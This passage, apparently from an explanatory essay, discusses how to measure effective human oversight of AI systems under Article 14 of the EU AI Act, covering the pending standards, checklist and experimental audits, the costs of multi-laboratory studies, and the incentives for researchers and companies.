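Regulators could give companies a reason to run comparable tests. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include certain decisions in hiring, education and credit scoring, but not ordinary programming, so the law is more likely to prompt oversight tests for hiring software than for coding agents.

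The obligation does not apply yet. It was due to start on August 2, 2026, for stand-alone high-risk systems, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect six days earlier and postponed it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the article will apply from December 2, 2027, to stand-alone systems, whose uses are listed in Annex III of the Act, and from August 2, 2028, to systems covered by Annex I. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes the Annex I systems as AI embedded in products that already fall under EU safety law.

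Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not specify how to measure effective oversight. The 2024 text, which Langer and colleagues reproduce in full, requires that overseers be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output, override it and stop it. It sets no minimum catch rate, response time or sample size. Its only numerical requirement for oversight is that two people separately confirm certain biometric identifications, with some exceptions.

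Langer and colleagues describe two ways to test compliance. An auditor could use a checklist, with items such as whether the system has a stop button and whether the overseer has been trained. A checklist is cheap, but a system can pass even if its overseers miss most errors. Alternatively, researchers could run an experiment in which overseers monitor the system for a set time, and measure whether the overseers detect errors and intervene correctly. An experiment tests oversight directly, but it takes expertise and money, and a company might have to repeat it after software updates or staff changes. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives no clear answer.

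They also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and companies could justify their choices afterwards. Small businesses, meanwhile, can't be sure that what they do is enough. Comparable studies could help with both problems. A small company that can't afford an experiment could rely on pooled results for similar systems, if researchers had measured those systems in the same way.

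A European standard may eventually supply the missing detail. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a notice from Germany's standards body, lists prEN 18229-3, a draft standard on human oversight whose public enquiry closed on October 7, 2026. Companies have good reason to follow such standards. SIST's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a Slovenian notice about a related standard, explains that products meeting a standard cited in the EU's Official Journal are presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements.

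The draft's table of contents, also published by DIN, includes sections on reaction time and on testing for automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an AI system's output. The section on testing for automation bias is less than a page long, which leaves little room for word-for-word instructions and reference data like those in ISO's driving procedures, although the standard could refer to a separate document that contains them.

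Other guidance is also provisional. *Human oversight guideline* (2025), from Spain's AI agency, AESIA, offers recommendations until the European standards are approved. According to DIN's *Information technology* (2025), a draft of ISO/IEC 42105, an international guide to human oversight, was open for comment until February 16, 2026.

### Costs and incentives

Large shared studies are expensive, but they may cost less than many small ones. Almaatouq and colleagues estimate that a typical behavioral paper costs about $100,000 in labor and only $1,000 in data collection, so 100 such papers would cost roughly $10 million. They think one integrative experiment could address the same questions for $2 million, split evenly between data and labor, even if it needed ten times as much data as all the papers together.

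The estimate is rough and probably too optimistic for research on supervision. It assumes that interpreting more data takes no more labor and that participants are cheap. Careful checking can cost more. Recchia and colleagues' experiment paid 106 freelancers $17.50 for each of 48 questions, so its basic payments would come to about $89,000 if everyone finished.

The coding study would be affordable by comparison. If each of the 400 programmers receives $100 for a two-hour session and each laboratory costs $10,000 to set up, eight laboratories would cost $120,000, excluding the cost of preparing the functions. One laboratory with 400 people would cost $50,000, but it could not match the precision of eight, however many more people it recruited.

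These prices also show how many people each laboratory should test. For a fixed budget, the most precise estimate comes from this number:

people per laboratory = √[(set-up cost / cost per person) × (σ² / τ²)]

With the values above, the best number is √(100 × 24), or about 49. If sharing ready-made software cut each laboratory's set-up cost to $1,000, the best number would fall to about 15, and the same money would pay for many more laboratories.

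Shared software would also let small laboratories take part. Almaatouq and colleagues expect that once someone has paid for the infrastructure, using it could cost less than running a conventional experiment. The punishment study ran on Empirica, a free platform its researchers had developed for large online experiments.

Career incentives may be a bigger obstacle than money. Universities reward researchers for leading their own projects but give them little credit for helping to run someone else's protocol in eight laboratories. Almaatouq and colleagues point to physics, where thousands of people may work on one experiment. Some collaborations choose junior members to present the results, and people who built the equipment become co-authors of later papers that use it. Similar credit could go to the people who collect and verify a shared set of AI errors, since every later study would depend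 on their work.

Companies have a different incentive problem, because a developer that publishes a low catch rate for its approval screen may lose customers to a competitor that never measured its own. Buyers could change this by asking every supplier for results on the same tasks. Hospitals and government agencies are well placed to do so, because they buy many AI systems and bear many of the consequences when an error gets through.
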